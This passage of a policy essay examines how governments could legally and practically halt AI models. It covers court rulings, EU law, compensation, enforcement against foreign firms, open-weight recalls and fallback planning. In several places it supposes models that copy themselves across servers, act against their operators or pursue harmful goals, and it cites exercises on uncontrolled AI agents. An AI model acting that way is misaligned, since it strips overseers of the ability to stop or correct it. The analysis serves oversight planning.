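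Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, summarises her view that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She would not have applied the law to a supplier that openly enforced its contract.

The two courts agree that officials can act before hearing from the company in a genuine emergency, but disagree about how much proof of urgency they need. Judge Lin has the stronger argument. According to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which makes it hard to believe that it couldn't wait a few days for a reply. The majority's view that the later review fixed the problem is also weak, because an official who has publicly condemned a company is less likely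 to change his mind than one who has not yet decided.

The retaliation question is closer. The D.C. Circuit reasonably pointed out that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years and that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. But Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, a ban far broader than the Pentagon needed to stop using Claude.

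On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations receive. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it. The label under the 2018 law remains in force. Axios reported in August that the government would probably appeal the California judgment.

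The Washington case matters more for future halt orders, because the AI Kill Switch Act would send companies' petitions to the same court. It also shows how long a challenge can take. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse, a database of civil rights cases, Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March and the ruling came 200 days later, even though the court had agreed to expedite the case. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, describing Anthropic's losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". Developers therefore cannot count on judges to pause a national security order.

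### What European law requires

Companies have similar rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property. Article 41 gives people the right to be heard before an EU institution takes a measure against them, and Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy and a fair hearing in court. Article 52 allows limits on these rights only if they have a basis in law and are proportionate.

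A measure is proportionate if it is suitable for its purpose, no milder measure would work equally well, and the harm to the company is not excessive compared with the benefit. Suppose the Commission asked a developer to withdraw a model because the model had helped with cyberattacks. Withdrawal would be suitable, but it would fail the second requirement if a filter worked just as well. The Commission could answer that users had already got around two earlier filters. An American court applying intermediate scrutiny asks a similar question but gives the government more room to choose a method.

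The EU's Court of Justice also accepts that officials sometimes have to act before a hearing. In *Kadi* (2008), it agreed that the EU could freeze a suspected terrorist financier's assets without warning, since he might otherwise have moved them. The Court still annulled the freeze because the EU had never told him the evidence against him, but it left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The same approach would be sensible for an AI order that was justified but badly handled.

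#### Acting under scientific uncertainty

The precautionary principle lets EU institutions act against a serious risk before scientists have established how large it is. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists disagreed about whether it made human infections harder to treat. The court also said that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough and that institutions need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow.

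The principle would help the Commission most with risks to health, such as a model that gives useful advice on making a pathogen. Test results from two independent laboratories would probably justify a temporary restriction, even if the developer disputed them, but a general fear that future models might become uncontrollable probably would not.

#### Compensation and the German nuclear ruling

European courts do not always require compensation either. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), Scottish fish farms had to destroy their stock after outbreaks of disease. The Court of Justice held that the right to property did not entitle them to payment. A developer that had to delete a dangerous model would face the same argument.

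Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave companies more protection in its ruling of 6 December 2016 on the nuclear phase-out. Parliament had extended the lives of nuclear plants in late 2010. After the Fukushima disaster, it passed a law in 2011 that reversed the extension and set fixed closing dates. The energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged that law.

Germany's Constitutional Court held that the country's nuclear phase-out was not an expropriation because the state had not acquired the plants for itself. It also held that parliament could reassess the risk of nuclear power after Fukushima. But the court required some remedy for two kinds of loss. Companies had invested in their plants during the few months when they could rely on an extension of the plants' operating lives, and RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use all the electricity production rights that an earlier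 law had promised them. After further litigation, the government agreed in 2021 to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

If a European government applied the same reasoning to AI, it could ban a class of models without paying for all the lost profits, though it might have to pay for investments it had specifically encouraged. For example, a developer that built a data centre after officials gave its model a five-year approval would have a much stronger claim than one that released a model without seeking approval.

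### Should governments pay even when they do not have to?

The main argument for compensating companies is that they would report problems sooner. Governments already use compensation this way for animal diseases. In Britain, a farmer whose flock catches bird flu receives compensation for healthy birds that officials cull, but not for birds that have already died or fallen ill. This gives farmers a financial reason to call the vet early.

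Suppose, for illustration, that a developer finds a dangerous flaw, a halt would cost it $50 million, and officials have a 20% chance of discovering the flaw themselves. Reporting the flaw would cost the company $50 million, while staying silent would cost it $10 million on average, so it has an incentive to stay silent. Compensation would have to cover more than 80% of the loss to make reporting cheaper. A fine of more than $200 million for concealment would have the same effect, because a 20% chance of losing $250 million costs $50 million on average. If better inspections raised the chance of discovery to 60%, compensation of just over 40% or a fine of about $34 million would be enough.

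The strongest argument against compensation is that it might make officials hesitate to order a halt. An agency that had to find $50 million in its own budget could wait for more evidence while the danger grew. Developers could also worry less about releasing risky models if taxpayers covered the cost of withdrawing them. And compensation would be expensive if the halt affected a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

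Governments can meet most of these objections by limiting who gets compensation. Paying it from a central fund instead of the agency's own budget would remove much of the agency's reason to hesitate before ordering a halt. The fund could cover part of the direct costs for developers that reported a flaw promptly, and more if the halt turned out to be a mistake. Developers that had hidden the flaw would get nothing. Customers such as hospitals might deserve priority over the developer, because they lose a service they depend on and had no control over the risk.

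## What can keep a halt order from working?

A company with no office or money in the country that issued a halt order may ignore the order, even if a court upholds it. Even a cooperative developer cannot retrieve model weights it has already published. Officials may also hesitate to stop a model that hospitals and banks use every day.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a US company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces and other state bodies. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking data protection law, and France later added €5.2 million. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and issued four orders to end continuing violations, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The privacy group noyb says Clearview ignores these fines, which total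 about €96 million.

Clearview can ignore European orders because it has no establishment in the EU and US courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. Enforcement efforts in Europe have therefore turned to its managers. The Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could fine them personally, as PPC Land reported, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. A conviction would not shut down the database, though it could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

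In Britain, Clearview AI and the Information Commissioner are still arguing about whether the regulator had any power over the company. The Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal allowed his appeal in part in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge in October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026) and had not published a ruling by early December.

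UK data law applies to a company abroad if its work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone, and argues that its services to foreign governments fall outside the law. Privacy International, a campaign group, replies that only the governments can claim that exemption. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company also argues that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview has had more than four years to contest the order.

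Frontier developers have much more to lose in Europe, where they have offices and paying customers, but fines are a slow way to put pressure on them. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine first. A large developer would probably obey a halt order to stay in the market rather than out of fear of having to pay a fine soon.

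### Acting through customers, app stores and payment firms

A government that cannot enforce an order against a foreign provider can often act against the provider's customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview. Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch regulator had warned of "hefty fines" for companies that work with Clearview. Clearview left Canada in 2020 while regulators there were investigating it and its police clients. This approach suits AI products sold to businesses, because businesses have offices and reputations to protect. It would hardly affect a free chatbot with millions of individual users.

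The AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The AI Office can address orders to the representative, but the representative does not run the model and cannot switch it off. The representative must also resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, so the EU could lose its local contact just as a dispute begins.

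App stores are a more dependable route, since Apple and Google have large businesses in nearly every country. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the newly banned "nudification" apps reach users through their platforms. Delisting an app would still leave the provider's website available.

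Payment firms can pressure a provider within days. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub over reports of child abuse videos, and the site removed millions of unverified videos the same month. After Congress barred companies in 2006 from accepting payments for illegal online gambling, several large foreign operators left the US market. Others stayed, and in 2011 prosecutors charged the founders of three of them with disguising payments to deceive banks. Cutting off payments would therefore work best against an AI company that wants to look respectable. It would not work against a company that offers its system for free.

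### What can other governments do within hours?

When the developer or server is in another country, the quickest solution is for that country's government to issue the order itself. Treaties help officials contact each other, but they do not create a power to halt AI. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, each member country keeps a contact point open at all hours, and one country can ask another to quickly preserve computer data. That would protect evidence of an AI attack but would not stop it. Full legal assistance takes much longer. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence.

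Police can shut down computers in several countries at once if they have time to prepare. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of hundreds of servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out. British investigators had spent nearly two years mapping it. Emotet returned that November anyway. An AI model that copied itself across borders could be harder to stop, because officials would have to map the copies while they spread.

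National AI institutes have worked together in an international network since 2024. They can share test results and tell a foreign government which engineer to call. An institute that has already tested a model could quickly judge whether a warning about it is credible. But the institutes have no power to order a foreign company to stop, and they depend on developers for access, as the UK's institute found when the June order interrupted its evaluations.

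If an AI agent were attacking British hospitals from a server in Canada, British officials could reach their Canadian counterparts within an hour. Canada would still need its own legal basis for disconnecting the server, perhaps a criminal warrant or the host's consent. Governments could save time by agreeing in advance which domestic legal power each would use and what evidence it would accept from the others.

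### Why a recall cannot reach downloaded weights

A downloaded model works without the developer's servers, so the developer can't disable it remotely. There are also many copies and altered versions. Alibaba said in August 2026 that people had downloaded its open-weight Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months and built over 300,000 derivatives from them (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's in 2026. Download totals don't show how many people hold a copy, because one company's software may download the same file thousands of times.

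The number of derivatives based on a model is a sign of how hard it would be to recall. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the Hugging Face site, with about 180 to 210 more appearing each day. At that rate, 2,500 to 2,900 more would appear in the two weeks a company normally gets to respond to a proposed EU order. Many have different names and owners, so an order would have to specify which ones it covers.

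Copies of a model can remain available after a company tries to withdraw it. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had shared the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown notices removed some links but not the copies. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, but users soon posted it at another address. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) likewise found that repackaged copies stay available after the original is gone.

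### What officials could still restrict

Removing an open-weight model's download page, stopping commercial hosts from running it and limiting large-scale compute would each reduce its use. The effects in the table are judgements based on how people obtain and run these models, not measurements.

| Measure | Whom it would stop | Who could carry on | Likely effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | New users and software that fetches the file automatically | Anyone with a copy or a link to another one | Small and brief for a popular model; larger for an obscure one |
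| Orders to commercial hosts | Customers who pay a company to run the model for them | Firms with their own chips, and customers of foreign hosts | Large for the biggest models; small for those that fit on a home computer |
| Limits on large-scale compute | Anyone who needs thousands of copies running at once | Anyone who needs only a few servers | Few users lost, but a lower limit on the scale of an attack |

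A model's size determines how much the hosts matter. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 chips, which in practice requires three servers of eight chips each. Few people have such servers at home, but anyone can rent them. At an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, the three servers would cost $48 an hour.

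Orders to commercial hosts would cut off most casual users of Kimi K3 but might miss a determined attacker who rented plain servers and loaded the weights privately. A model's large size also helps enforcement only temporarily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less.

Restrictions also hurt lawful users. Ofonagoro reports in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* that nearly 200 US startups have urged Washington not to ban Chinese open-weight models, warning of higher costs and less competition. A ban would be easiest to enforce against companies like these, which obey the law and are the least likely to use a model for an attack.

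### How the EU and US rules treat open weights

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open models from some duties, including preparing technical documentation and appointing a representative. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can therefore ask the provider of a powerful open model to withdraw or recall it. According to a recital in the Act, compliance measures may be harder to implement after an open release, so providers should assess the risks beforehand.

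Most people who adapt a model take on few of these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hardly any of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives would come close to that threshold. The Commission could still enforce other parts of the Act against companies that build products on them.

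The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a developer that only publishes weights. Under the US House text, a cloud company that offered someone else's open-weight model could be covered, but only if it earned enough from that model to meet the bill's revenue threshold. How a company makes its weights available is one factor for the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider when updating the definitions, and the Secretary might use it to extend the duties to more hosts.

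The bill's main sponsor, Ted Lieu, is more concerned about closed models for now. In an August interview, he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). This priority makes sense while closed models are the most capable, because they are also the ones an order can stop.

### How much time a halt can buy

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In October, the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. The cyber capabilities of open-weight models are already dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers used the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

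If a government halts a closed model because of its hacking ability, the government may have about half a year before anyone can download a comparable model. The halt might lengthen that period a little, because rivals cannot train on an offline model's answers. The time is valuable only if defenders use it to repair software, which they can do faster with the halted model. That was a good reason for the Commerce Department to restore Mythos 5 to operators of critical infrastructure before letting the public use Fable 5 again.

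Stopping a model that is acting against its operator's wishes still prevents the damage it would have done, even if an equally capable model appears six months later.

### What breaks when a model goes offline

The June 2026 suspension is the best available evidence on how a halt affects customers, but it was a mild test. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept running, according to Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the member of parliament Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, but they are very unlikely to have made essential services depend on it in three days.

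Cybersecurity teams lost more because some had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had opened the model to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

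A longer halt of an established model would do far more damage. Birchall (2026) reports in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* that Anthropic has over 300,000 business customers. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that businesses had no ready alternative. Nolan cites EU estimates that the bloc relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. A US order could therefore disrupt public services in European countries whose governments had no say in it.

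Accidental outages show how far such a disruption can spread. On 10 June 2025, a routine server update left many ChatGPT users without service for most of the day. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia affected customers, including British banks and the UK tax authority, for about 15 hours. Two automated programs had clashed and wiped the network address of a database that many other Amazon services relied on. A month later, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for several hours.

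The Amazon and Cloudflare faults harmed organisations that had no direct connection with the part that failed, which is a reason not to halt an AI system through its cloud or network supplier. All these outages lasted only hours, though, and many customers waited for service to return. During an 18-day halt, customers would have to replace the model or do the work themselves.

### Fallbacks, throttling and exemptions

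One of the graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act is moving users to an earlier version of the model, which is often the least disruptive response. Halting the newer model would free the chips needed to run the earlier one. However, the earlier version must not share the dangerous flaw, and customers such as hospitals need to have tested it before the emergency.

Gartner advised companies to choose their own fallback for each task instead of accepting the developer's automatic choice. Some tasks can go to another company's model. Others need abilities that only the halted model had, so people have to take over or the work has to stop. A hospital can't rely on people taking over if it no longer has enough staff to do the work by hand.

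Staged throttling restricts a model in steps before anyone switches it off. Officials might first limit each account to a fifth of its usual requests, then disable the model's ability to run code, and stop it completely only if the danger continued. Customers could move their most important work in the meantime. Throttling is useful when many people are misusing a model, because it limits how much each of them can do. It is a poor choice against a model that is copying itself, because copying takes very little time.

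Whether critical services should be exempt also depends on the kind of danger. If criminals are misusing a model, letting a power company keep access adds little risk, but if the model itself is pursuing a harmful goal, the power company may be the worst place to leave it running. In that case, the exemption should instead give hospitals and utilities priority on the servers running the older fallback model.

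#### When a halt costs too much to order

These preparations affect whether officials will order a halt. In the earlier example, a shutdown that cost users $200 million and prevented half of a $20 billion loss was worthwhile if an attack was more than 2% likely. If fallbacks let customers continue four-fifths of their work, the cost would drop to about $40 million and the threshold to 0.4%. Without fallbacks, the cost grows as more organisations adopt the model, so officials need stronger evidence to halt a widely used model than an obscure one.

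Political pressure against a halt also grows as a system becomes more established. Within two days of the June order, cybersecurity executives were urging the administration to lift it. The heads of Nvidia, Adobe and other companies also pressed for access to be restored, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. The two models affected had barely launched. A government might not dare to halt one that had been in use in banking and health care for two years.

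Bank regulators have faced a similar problem, and responded in part by requiring large banks to plan for their own failure. AI regulators could require hospitals, utilities and banks to show that they can work for a week without their main model. This would cost money and make them somewhat less efficient, but it would also protect them from ordinary outages.

### Have governments rehearsed a halt?

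The US cybersecurity agency CISA held exercises on AI security incidents in June and September 2024, the first with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. The exercises led to a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. The playbook does not settle who may order a model to stop in an emergency.

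In 2025, RAND, a US think tank, ran an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controlled. They found it hard to choose a response before they knew whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or the AI itself was responsible. Who is responsible also affects whether the laws described earlier apply, because the President's economic powers require a foreign threat and the power to close wire communications requires a war or threat of war.

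In 2025, another RAND researcher, Michael Vermeer, examined what governments could do if an AI had already spread around the world. He considered shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other AI programs to hunt down the first. All three options were risky, and none was sure to work. His study strongly supports acting while a model is still on a few known servers.

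The June order was an unplanned test of the simplest case, in which one cooperative company switched off two new models in an evening. A more useful exercise would involve an established model, a hospital that depends on it, a foreign regulator, and a cloud host that does not know which customer is running it. The exercise would measure how long it takes to stop the last copy and whether the hospital's fallback works. It should also include the restart, since officials would have to decide what evidence is enough to turn the model back on.
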